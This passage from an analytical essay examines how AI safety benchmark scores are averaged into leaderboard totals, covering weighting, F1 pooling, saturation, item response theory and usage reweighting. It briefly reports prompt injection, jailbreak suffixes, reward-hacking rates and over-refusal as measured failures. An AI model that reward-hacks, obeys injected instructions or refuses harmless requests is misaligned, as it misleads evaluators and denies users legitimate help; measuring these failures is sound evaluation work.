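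GenderCARE alone accounted for half of aiXamine's 208,324 prompts. If aiXamine had pooled all of them, its total would have mostly measured gender bias.

The 2026 paper also ranks models by an overall score, which matches the simple mean of the nine service scores: the published totals are 81.8 for GPT-5 and 80.0 for Claude 4.5, the same as the averages of their service scores. The total is therefore an average of averages, and a test's weight depends on how many other tests share its service. Each of the seven tests in the Hallucination service makes up 1.6% of the total. The only test in the out-of-distribution robustness service makes up 11.1%, as much as all of the Safety Alignment tests together. It checks whether a model can still judge the sentiment of a text after someone has added typos or rewritten it in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible.

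Equal weights for services are at least easy to understand. Deniz and colleagues tested how much the ranking of models depends on them by drawing up six sets of weights for different uses, such as healthcare and coding. Switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the pairwise orderings among the top 15 models.

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) brings together 57 safety datasets with between 40 and 90,000 prompts each. Its safety score appears to be a simple average. The top model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has a published average of 0.90, which matches the simple mean of its task scores. Weighting those scores by the full size of each dataset would give roughly 0.94, and the largest dataset would have more than a fifth of the weight. The leaderboard also combines safety with capability, using a rule other than the arithmetic mean.

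The leaderboard probably did not run all those prompts. Most of the task scores are multiples of 0.05, which is what 20 prompts per task would produce. If each task had about 20, the prompt-weighted and simple averages would be nearly equal, because the sampling would already have given the tasks about the same weight. With so few prompts, a single response could also move a task's score by 0.05.

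SafeText, a dataset about physical safety, has scores for only 19 of the 25 models in the results table. If a model is missing one score, counting that score as zero instead of leaving it out would lower the model's average by up to 0.018. Many neighbouring models on the leaderboard are 0.01 apart or less, so this could change their order.

The division into tasks also affects the weights. Five of the tasks come from the same 2023 paper by Bianchi and colleagues. They contain 518 prompts in total and have 8.8% of the weight, while BBQ, with 58,492 prompts, is one task and has 1.8%. Li and colleagues made ten of the other tasks themselves by applying different attack methods to prompts, and these have 17.5% of the weight. Only two of the 57 tasks are labelled as testing excessive caution, so over-refusal has about 3.5% of the weight. On aiXamine, over-refusal is a whole service and has 11.1%,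 so a model that refuses too much would lose about three times as many points there for the same behaviour.

Some newer leaderboards keep risks separate. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's report on the launch gives a separate rate for each risk it covers and no combined figure. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best on prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. The tracker also covers ideological bias and excessive use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It is unclear what an average of all 17 would estimate. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a leaderboard about risks to national security and public safety, also keeps its risk and over-refusal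 scores separate.

### Developers' own figures

Developers choose their own safety tests and can also choose how to summarise the results. The overall rate of safe responses that a developer publishes, for instance in a new model's system card, may be an average across many policy areas and several languages, each with its own number of prompts. Suppose a developer tests a model on 9,000 prompts in English and 200 in each of five other languages, and the model responds safely to 99% of the English prompts and 90% of the others. The safe-response rate is 98.1% over all 10,000 prompts, but the average over the six languages is 91.5%. The developer could report either figure as the "overall" rate.

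To tell which one it is, a reader needs the rate and the number of prompts for each language and each policy area. A developer may have written many more prompts about fraud than about child safety, for example. Knowing that the tests covered six languages doesn't help if 90% of the prompts were in one of them. Without these figures, the overall rate can still be useful for comparing two models from the same developer if both answered the same prompts, but it can't be compared with another developer's rate.

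### From a leaderboard to a company's grade

Organizations often reuse totals that others computed. The Future of Life Institute used HELM Safety's average as an indicator in the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies, and its Current Harms domain has nine indicators, including HELM Safety's average and three other benchmark totals. The index prints the components of all four totals, so readers can test which formula fits each one.

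| Total in the index | Components shown | What fits the published totals |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 5 benchmarks | Simple average, leaving out BBQ for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| TrustLLM | 6 dimensions | Simple average |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | 6 measures | Simple average of the measures available |
| AIR-Bench | 4 risk areas | Not a simple average of the four |

The index doesn't give a formula for the first three. It describes the AIR-Bench total as a mean over 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories, so the total need not equal the simple mean of four broad areas. The two are within 0.01 of each other for five of the eight models with results, but for Mistral Large 2512 the published total is 0.40 and the simple mean is 0.33.

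Gemini 3.1 Pro's published AIR-Bench total is 0.77, but its scores in the four areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average with no negative weights can't be lower than its lowest component, so either one of the figures is wrong or the total covers responses that the four areas leave out. This check is easy to run on any published total because it doesn't require knowing the weights or the number of prompts.

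A benchmark's description can also change when its scores are reused. The index describes HarmBench as a test of "jailbreak resistance", meaning resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But HELM Safety reported results on such prompts separately from its main HarmBench scores. Nine models scored 25.9% lower on average when an adversarial suffix was added to the prompts. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, fell from 0.913 to 0.625. Using the lower score would have reduced its total by almost 0.06.

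HELM Safety's effect on a company's grade from the Future of Life Institute can't be calculated, because the institute set no fixed weights for indicators within a domain. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, each grading only some of the domains and deciding how much a benchmark total should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade. The overall grade is another simple average over groups of different sizes, since the domains have between four and ten indicators.

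The reviewers clearly didn't follow HELM Safety's ranking. Alibaba Cloud had the highest HELM Safety total, 0.98, but got a C− for Current Harms, while Anthropic had 0.96 and got a B−. This isn't surprising, because Current Harms also covers areas such as user privacy and military use. The index's summary still includes praise for Alibaba Cloud's stronger-than-expected benchmark performance and advice to Mistral to improve its weak results.

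The index retrieved its HELM Safety scores on May 31, 2026, one day before the leaderboard stopped taking new evaluations. Future editions will need another source for newer models, and if that source computes its total differently, a company's score could change even if its models behave the same.

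## Checking that the scores can be combined

An evaluator can average any scores between 0 and 1, even if they have nothing else in common. Whether the average is meaningful depends on what each score counts, how much it varies between models, and how it relates to the other scores.

### Units and direction

Safety benchmarks report several kinds of percentage. The table below compares four of them and gives the result for an imaginary model that refuses every prompt.

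| Measure | What it counts | Safer direction | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Questions answered correctly | Higher | 0% |
| Judge rubric | Average rating of responses to harmful prompts | Higher | About 100% |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that produce a harmful response | Lower | 0% |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless prompts refused | Lower | 100% |

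*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) subtracts attack success rates from 100%. If an evaluator does the same with the last two scores here, the model that refuses everything scores 0%, 100%, 100% and 0%, for a simple average of 50%. A model that does moderately badly on all four could get the same average.

Scores that run in the same direction can still be on different scales. Guessing earns about 0.33 on BBQ, but HarmBench has no such floor. HELM Safety's judge models rate responses on a five-point scale, and the published scores give partial credit for intermediate ratings. A model with 0.75 on SimpleSafetyTests might have given 75 perfect responses and 25 terrible ones, or 100 slightly flawed ones. Stewart, Botter and colleagues reanalysed HELM Safety's results in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), counting a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top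 rating. Under that rule, the first set of responses would still score 0.75, and the second would score 0.

Two scores can also share a benchmark's name but measure different things. HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests to the model directly, while Mazeika and colleagues originally applied 16 attack methods to them and used a different judge. Subtracting their attack success rate from 1 therefore doesn't make it comparable with HELM Safety's score.

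An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks shows roughly how much scoring rules can change results. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions and examined every step from the prompt to the final average. These benchmarks test knowledge and skill rather than safety, but safety evaluators face the same choices.

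The most extreme case is a task where models identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. The benchmark leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so it scored 100.0%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would give 0.2%. On another benchmark, SecEval, the same model scored 9.5%, partly because the instructions led it to select the wrong number of options.

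The simple average of those two scores would be 54.8% under the original rules, and 4.9% if unreadable answers on the first task counted as wrong. Berriche and colleagues also reran both tests with the same model and questions, but standardised the prompts, response limits and methods of reading answers. The scores became 70.9% and 78.3%, for an average of 74.6%.

Other rules had large effects too:

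- Two benchmarks ask models to rate how severe a vulnerability is. One reports the average error, so lower is better, and the other converts the error to a percentage, so higher is better. The mismatch moved models by up to five places out of ten.
- When models name the group behind an attack, a strict rule accepts only the right group, while a lenient one also gives credit for related groups. Scores under different rules were up to 70 points apart.
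- SecEval limited responses to five tokens, which was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's provider allowed. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because the error messages happened to contain some correct letters. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

After standardisation, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Some choices, such as whether to give partial credit, have several defensible answers, so Berriche and colleagues don't present their version as the only correct one. They recommend storing the raw responses so that anyone can apply a different rule later without rerunning the models.

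A technical fault can raise a model's score on a safety benchmark. An empty response to a request for bomb-making instructions contains nothing harmful, so a judge may well pass it, whereas an empty response to a multiple-choice question would be marked wrong. It is therefore worth counting the empty, cut-off and unreadable responses on each benchmark, and reading a few, before averaging the scores.

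### Why F1 scores don't pool like pass rates

Some benchmarks test safeguards, which are programs that decide whether a prompt or an AI agent's behaviour is unsafe. Their usual measure is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the safeguard flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

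TP is the number of unsafe items that the safeguard flags, FP is the number of safe items it flags, and FN is the number of unsafe items it misses. Safe items that it lets through don't appear in the formula.

F1 depends on the share of items that are unsafe. A safeguard that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.90 on a benchmark where half the items are unsafe, and 0.64 on one where a tenth are. Its error rates are the same on both, so the average of the two scores partly reflects each benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe items.

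F1 works less well on benchmarks whose items are all safe or all unsafe. If every item is safe, recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If every item is unsafe, precision is 1 whenever the safeguard flags anything, and a safeguard that flags everything gets a perfect F1.

Pooling is also a problem because computing F1 from the combined counts of several benchmarks doesn't give the prompt-weighted average of their F1 scores. The example below has two benchmarks of 1,000 items each, with 500 unsafe items in benchmark 1 and 50 in benchmark 2.

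| | Benchmark 1 (TP, FP, FN) | F1 | Benchmark 2 (TP, FP, FN) | F1 | Mean of the two | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 450, 50, 50 | 0.900 | 25, 25, 25 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.864 |
| Safeguard B | 452, 50, 48 | 0.902 | 50, 95, 0 | 0.513 | 0.708 | 0.839 |

The benchmarks are the same size, so the simple and prompt-weighted averages of the F1 scores are equal. Pooled F1 is much higher. It weights each benchmark's F1 by 2TP + FP + FN, the number of unsafe items plus the number of flagged items. For safeguard A, those weights are 1,000 and 100.

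The number of flagged items depends on the safeguard, so each safeguard gets its own weights. Safeguard B has a higher F1 on both benchmarks but a lower pooled F1, because it flags more items on the harder benchmark, which gives that benchmark more weight. This reversal can't happen with pass rates if both systems answer the same prompts.

*RePolicy* avoids the reversal because its total is the simple average of six separate F1 scores. That average still has the other weakness, as the last two columns of this table show.

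| Benchmark | Examples | Unsafe | F1 of RePolicy-4B | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.4 | 66.7 |
| R-Judge | 1,242 | 56.5% | 82.2 | 72.2 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 289 | 65.4% | 62.8 | 79.1 |
| ASSEBench | 1,476 | 54.6% | 88.1 | 70.6 |
| HINTBench | 709 | 82.2% | 97.2 | 90.2 |
| AgentHazard | 2,653 | 100.0% | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Simple average | | | 88.2 | 79.8 |

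A program that called everything unsafe would average 79.8, higher than 16 of the 19 existing systems in the comparison. On OpenAgentSafety, it would score higher than all 19 and RePolicy-4B. It would be useless, because it would block every action an agent took.

*RePolicy* notes that AgentHazard can't measure false alarms because it has no safe examples. The paper's main result would hold without AgentHazard. RePolicy-4B would still lead, with an average of 85.9, but second place would go to GPT-5.4, 3.6 points behind, instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

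The mix in *Gate AI* varies even more, with 16 datasets ranging from entirely harmless to entirely attacks. Always predicting an attack would give a pooled F1 of 84.4%. With a threshold that keeps false alarms to 1%, Gate's pooled F1 is 97.4% and its simple average is 95.7%. The simple average skips datasets with only one kind of item if F1 is undefined there. This presumably excludes the two entirely harmless datasets (1,310 of the 12,111 samples), although their false alarms count in the pooled F1. If so, the two averages cover different data as well as using different weights.

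For individual datasets, *Gate AI* reports F1 on balanced datasets, recall on those that contain only attacks, and the share of prompts correctly let through on harmless ones. Each result is meaningful, but the three measures shouldn't be averaged together. It would be better to compute recall on all the unsafe items in each benchmark and the false-alarm rate on all the safe ones, then average each rate separately across benchmarks. Both rates have fixed denominators, and neither depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items.

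### Saturation and effective weight

Even when all scores are plain pass rates, equal weights don't give benchmarks equal influence. A saturated benchmark, on which nearly all models score close to the maximum, adds almost the same amount to every total, so it does little to separate the models.

In the HELM Safety results for 81 models that Stewart and colleagues downloaded in June 2026, average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the unsafe part of XSTest, but 0.67 on HarmBench. HarmBench has a nominal weight of one fifth in the simple average, but its influence on the ranking can be far larger.

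A benchmark's effective weight is its share of the variance in the models' totals:

effective weight of benchmark k = w_k × cov(s_k, T) / var(T)

Here T is the total, and the covariance and variance are taken over the models. The effective weights sum to 1 because the weighted scores sum to T. For the six 2025 models whose scores the Future of Life Institute tabulated, the simple averages have a variance of 0.00265. The HarmBench scores have a covariance of 0.0109 with those averages. Multiplying this by HarmBench's weight of one fifth gives 0.00218, which is 82% of the variance.

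| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Effective weight, six 2025 models | Same models, rescaled scores | Effective weight, seven 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 8.7% | 21.7% | 7.6% |
| BBQ | 20% | 4.6% | 16.1% | 48.1% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 4.0% | 25.7% | 3.1% |
| XSTest | 20% | 0.5% | 10.6% | 8.5% |

HarmBench dominates the combined score because the six models' scores on it range from 0.40 to 0.98, while their scores on each of the other benchmarks differ by at most 0.08. If the benchmarks were weighted by the number of prompts that HELM Safety runs, HarmBench's nominal weight would fall to 14%, but its effective weight would still be 76%.

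Effective weights depend on which models are compared. Among the seven 2026 models from the earlier comparison, BBQ has the largest effective weight, mostly because Mistral Large 2512 scored 0.14 on it. The formula for the total was the same in both years, but the ranking, which had mainly reflected refusals of harmful requests, came to depend more on questions about stereotypes. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, shows a similar pattern. It gives its seven scores equal nominal weights, but the scores that vary more between models have larger effective weights.

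One response is to rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same spread, usually by subtracting the benchmark's mean across models and dividing by its standard deviation. The fourth column of the table shows that this brings the effective weights much closer together. They are still unequal, because a benchmark whose scores correlate positively with the others' contributes more to the variance than one whose scores don't.

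Rescaling has a serious drawback, though, because it magnifies small differences on saturated benchmarks. For the six 2025 models, a difference of 0.01 on XSTest would count as much as a difference of about 0.18 on HarmBench. Four or five responses on XSTest would therefore count as much as 70 on HarmBench. Much of a 0.01 difference may be chance or rounding.

Rescaled totals also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.056 on the ordinary simple average, but the two are practically tied on rescaled scores. Dropping DeepSeek R1 then puts Gemini ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, although neither model's responses have changed. Removing R1 narrows the spread on XSTest and AnthropicRedTeam, where Gemini does better than Claude, so those leads count for more. This is a good reason to keep the original scale for a safety total that people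 will cite over time, and to publish the effective weights next to the nominal ones.

There is no agreed threshold for saturation. Stanford AIMS marks all five HELM Safety benchmarks as saturated, including HarmBench, while Stewart and colleagues treat HarmBench as the only one of their four refusal tests that still separates models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) measures spread as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the models' scores, so that one or two extreme models don't make a saturated benchmark look informative.

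High scores can also hide large relative differences between models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam. Some scored about 0.957 and others 0.999. On 1,000 prompts, that is roughly 43 unsafe responses compared with one. In an average, this is a difference of only 0.04, but a company with millions of users might care a great deal about it.

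A saturated benchmark is still worth keeping, though it works better as a minimum requirement than as one fifth of an average. SimpleSafetyTests barely separates most models, but GLM 5.1's score of 0.81 on it is alarming because almost all the others pass.

### Benchmarks that overlap

Influence also becomes unequal when several benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a suite of six capability benchmarks in which two, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Averaging all six effectively counts that one ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left the overall ranking similar, but the top model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. In that suite, the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

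Sometimes benchmarks overlap because they contain the same questions. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a popular leaderboard for vision-language models averages eight benchmarks, two of which share some questions. A model's answer to a shared question counts in both scores. Evaluators can easily check for duplicate prompts before they run any of the benchmarks.

### Whether one property lies behind the scores

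People often read a total safety score as a measure of how safe a model is, which assumes that a single property drives the results. Researchers can test that assumption with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams.

The theory treats each prompt as an exam question and each model as a candidate with an unknown ability, θ. In a common version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

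P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the prompt's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. If a model's ability is one unit above a prompt's difficulty, it has an 88% chance of passing when a is 2, and a 62% chance when a is 0.5. Researchers estimate all these values from a table of which models passed which prompts. They can also give each model several abilities, and if that improves the predictions a lot, one number isn't enough to describe how the models behave.

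Stewart and colleagues did this for HarmBench, using 81 models and 398 prompts. They fitted each version to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is lower for better predictions. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, while a version with three abilities, one for each type of prompt, had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from 72% to 77%. The version with three abilities had the lower log-loss on every split.

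The three types were 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Abilities on the first two correlated at 0.79. Ability on the copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that can't reproduce the text will pass even if it never refuses a request.

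The copyright prompts seem to account for most of the problem. On all the prompts, the standard one-ability version described above had a log-loss of 0.470, much worse than the 0.258 for three abilities. After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, one ability gave 0.293 and two gave 0.278. Two abilities still did better on every split, but the gap was small, and they caution that it doesn't establish two distinct properties. Without the copyright prompts, HarmBench may be close enough to a single measure for many purposes.

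HarmBench's score is a prompt-weighted average, and it makes up a fifth of HELM Safety's simple average. Copyright accounts for a quarter of HarmBench's prompts and therefore 5% of the HELM Safety average, while chemical and biological harm, with 56 prompts, accounts for 2.8%. An evaluator could correct this imbalance by reporting copyright separately.

Mixing the types also affected comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still had different pass rates on 13 prompts. When they matched the models on ability within each type of prompt instead, only one of these differences remained. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of predictions, because the groups were small, with 21 and 11 models, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other.

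A second study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. It estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the pattern in those estimates. This second step used the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

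The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), while refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65. The names are only rough summaries. For example, Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, falls under truthfulness. The number of factors is also uncertain, because one statistical test favoured two, but the finding that one factor is too few is more secure.

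The most important result for averaging is that benchmarks within the first factor conflict. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. The correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77 for HarmBench and a similar benchmark. A developer can therefore raise a model's HarmBench score and lower its OR-Bench-Hard score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

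A model could raise its simple average on this suite by refusing more requests, because five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal. If a stricter model gained 10 points on each of the five and lost 40 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average would still rise by 1.25 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

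The same conflict can occur inside one benchmark. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If every correct decision counts equally, a model that refuses everything scores 0.44 and one that answers everything scores 0.56. Two middling scores could come from opposite faults, so it makes sense to split XSTest into its two parts before averaging.

Even if the scores share a single strong factor, that factor might not be safety. Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability and found that scores on many of them rose with capability. MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots meet users' preferences, had a correlation of 79% with capability. A total built from such benchmarks could improve every year just because models were becoming more capable.

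### An index can be useful without measuring one property

Despite these objections, a safety total could be useful as a summary of how a model did on a fixed basket of tests. A consumer price index works in a similar way. It combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, which have different causes and often move in different directions. Nobody thinks a single hidden property drives them all, but the index is still useful because it measures what a fixed basket of goods costs.

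Stewart and colleagues accept part of this. They say a composite can still rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. They object to using it as evidence about a particular behaviour.

A total can therefore support only fairly narrow claims. DeepSeek R1's simple average of 0.866 and Grok-4's 0.838 show that R1 did better on average across HELM Safety's five benchmarks, with each counting equally. If a developer runs the same suite on two versions of a model, the totals can also show whether the newer version did better overall on that suite. Neither claim requires the benchmarks to measure the same thing.

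The totals don't show that R1 is better than Grok-4 at any particular task. Grok-4 scored higher on XSTest, and the two tied on AnthropicRedTeam. The totals also don't show how the models would compare on a kind of harm that the suite leaves out. Inferring that would require a common property connecting the new harm to the existing tests, and the evidence for such a property is weak.

Unlike prices, safety scores have no common unit, and evaluators have no equivalent of the data on household purchases that statisticians use to weight prices. When an evaluator averages HarmBench with a test of over-refusal, the weights imply how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, even if nobody has considered that number.

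## Choosing weights that answer a stated question

Weights can be read as the probabilities of picking each benchmark. Suppose someone picks benchmark k with probability w_k, then picks one of its prompts at random and gives it to the model. If every response either passes or fails, the chance of a safe response is Σ w_k s_k, which is the model's total. With partial credit, the total is the expected score. Choosing weights therefore means choosing which mix of prompts the total describes. Each kind of weight has its own target quantity, which is what the total is supposed to estimate.

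| Weights | What the total estimates |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts | The chance of a safe response to a random prompt from the pooled set |
| Equal | The chance of a safe response to a random prompt from a randomly chosen benchmark |
| Share of real use | The chance of a safe response to a random request from real users, among the kinds tested |
| Share of real use × severity | How much harm the model's responses cause on average, after rescaling |

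An evaluator can compute prompt weights and equal weights from the suite alone. Usage and severity weights need evidence about the world outside it.

### Reweighting to real use

Epidemiologists have faced a similar problem since the 19th century. Old people die at higher rates than young people, so a country with many pensioners can have a high death rate even if it is a healthy place to live. The usual remedy is direct standardisation, which applies each population's death rates by age to one reference population. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, illustrate it with two imaginary groups of 10,000 people:

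| Age | Group A: share of people | Group A: deaths per 1,000 | Group B: share of people | Group B: deaths per 1,000 | Share of reference population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 10% | 20 | 60% | 30 | 30% |
| 25–64 | 30% | 40 | 30% | 50 | 30% |
| 65 and over | 60% | 60 | 10% | 70 | 40% |
| Crude rate | | 50 | | 40 | |
| Standardised rate | | 42 | | 52 | |

Group B has the higher death rate at every age but the lower crude rate, because most of its members are young. This is a case of Simpson's paradox. Standardising both groups with the reference population's weights removes it, giving group A a rate of 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 and group B a rate of 52.

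To apply this to safety scores, replace the age groups with categories of harmful request, the death rates with failure rates, and the reference population with the mix of requests that users send. Yu and colleagues did something close to this with refusal rates from AIR-Bench. They multiplied each model's failure rate in a category by that category's share of queries in WildChat, which gives a rough frequency of harmful responses in real use. The same shares, scaled to sum to 1, can serve as weights. Here they are for two models from 2024:

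| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Usage weight | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.978 | 0.900 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 2.0% | 0.910 | 0.822 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 11.4% | 0.828 | 0.793 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 85.8% | 0.688 | 0.802 |
| Simple average | | | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| Usage-weighted average | | | 0.711 | 0.802 |

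Claude 3 Opus refused more often in three of the four categories and leads on the simple average. Llama 3 8B leads by 0.09 on usage weights because most of the harmful requests in WildChat are for sexual content, the one category where it refused more often than Opus. By this estimate, Opus would comply with about 2,000 harmful requests in every 100,000 queries, and Llama with about 1,370. Whether that makes Llama safer depends on how harmful those responses are, which usage weights don't measure.

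Usage weights also depend heavily on whose usage they describe. Anderson and Rosenberg say that no "correct" reference population exists, and the choice greatly affects their figures. The US death rate for 1995 was 503.9 per 100,000 when standardised to the 1940 population and 918.5 when standardised to the 2000 population. The trend was less sensitive to the choice, with the rate falling between 1979 and 1995 by 12.6% on the 1940 standard and 9.2% on the 2000 standard. A standardised rate is useful for comparisons but means little by itself.

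A usage-weighted safety total also needs different weights for different applications, because a homework helper and a companion chatbot get very different requests. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about benchmarks in general. Counting every prompt equally makes sense if the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, but benchmark prompts rarely are, and which requests matter depends on the application.

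Reference populations go out of date too. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes how health agencies have handled this. The International Agency for Research on Cancer still uses a world population proposed in 1960, partly because its analysis found that a newer one barely changed the relative risks between countries. Japan's National Cancer Center publishes its mortality figures using both an old and a new standard population. Publishing both seems the better approach for AI safety scores, because people's use of chatbots changes much faster than a country's age structure.

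### What usage weights can't fix

Usage weights correct the mix of categories but not the prompts within each category. If a benchmark's self-harm prompts are blunter than what distressed people type, its self-harm failure rate will be wrong for real users, no matter how the category is weighted.

A developer with access to real conversations can avoid the problem by testing on those. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then counted the bad replies. Because the prompts were a random sample of real use, a simple average over them already weighted each kind of request by how often it occurred.

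The forecasts were informative but rough. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a form of reward hacking, when the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall, but the simulation did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Outside researchers can try the same method with WildChat, which gave weaker but useful predictions.

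A random sample of real use contains too few rare requests to measure how often a model fails on them. At WildChat's rate, only about five in 10,000 queries would concern self-harm. Standardisation works better here because an evaluator can test every category with several hundred prompts, then weight the results by each category's share of real use.

Even a dedicated test has limits when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. A clean result on 138 prompts halves the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds. No choice of weights can supply the missing evidence, so claims about very rare catastrophes need evidence other than an average.

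If a suite also tests for over-refusal of harmless requests, weighting by share of all usage would give that test nearly all the weight, because the four categories in the table make up only about 7% of WildChat's queries and most of the rest are presumably harmless. Separate usage-weighted totals for harmful and harmless requests are more informative.

### The best case for prompt weights

Prompt weights are the right choice when every benchmark estimates the same underlying rate. Suppose a model responds safely with probability p to any prompt in the suite, and its responses are independent. Its score on benchmark k then has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n_k, and the variance of the total is

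variance = p(1 − p) Σ w_k² / n_k

Among weights that sum to 1, the variance of the weighted average is smallest when w_k is proportional to n_k, which gives p(1 − p)/Σ n_k. Any other weights increase the variance, for example by giving too much weight to a noisy score from a small benchmark.

A simple average can be much less precise than a prompt-weighted one. With one benchmark of 9,000 prompts, another of 100, and p = 0.9, the standard error is 0.003 for the prompt-weighted average and 0.015 for the simple average. HELM Safety runs 2,944 prompts, and a simple average of its benchmark scores is about as precise as a pooled average over 1,494 prompts, roughly half as many.

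The assumption of a common rate is reasonable for random portions of one test or for batches of questions from the same template. It is clearly false for HELM Safety as a whole. Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench's 400 prompts and 0.97 on XSTest's 450, and chance can't explain such a gap. When the rates differ, the pooled average is a very precise estimate of a quantity that depends on how many prompts each benchmark's creators happened to produce.

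### Allowing for differences between benchmarks

Medical researchers often combine trials that differ both in size and in what they measure, and their standard method gives weights that fall between prompt weights and equal weights. It assumes that each benchmark has its own true score, meaning the score a model would get with an unlimited number of prompts of the same kind, and that these true scores vary around a mean. The variance of the true scores is τ², so τ is their standard deviation. The weights, which *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* sets out for scientific studies, become

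w_k ∝ 1 / (s_k(1 − s_k)/n_k + τ²)

The first term in the denominator is the sampling variance of a pass rate, which shrinks as the benchmark grows. The term τ² is the same for every benchmark, whatever its size. Statisticians call these random-effects weights. With τ = 0 they reduce to fixed-effect weights, which assume that all the benchmarks share one true score.

Take two benchmarks with 100 and 1,000 prompts, and a model that scores 0.9 on both:

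| τ | Weight of the small benchmark relative to the large one | Small benchmark's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 48% |

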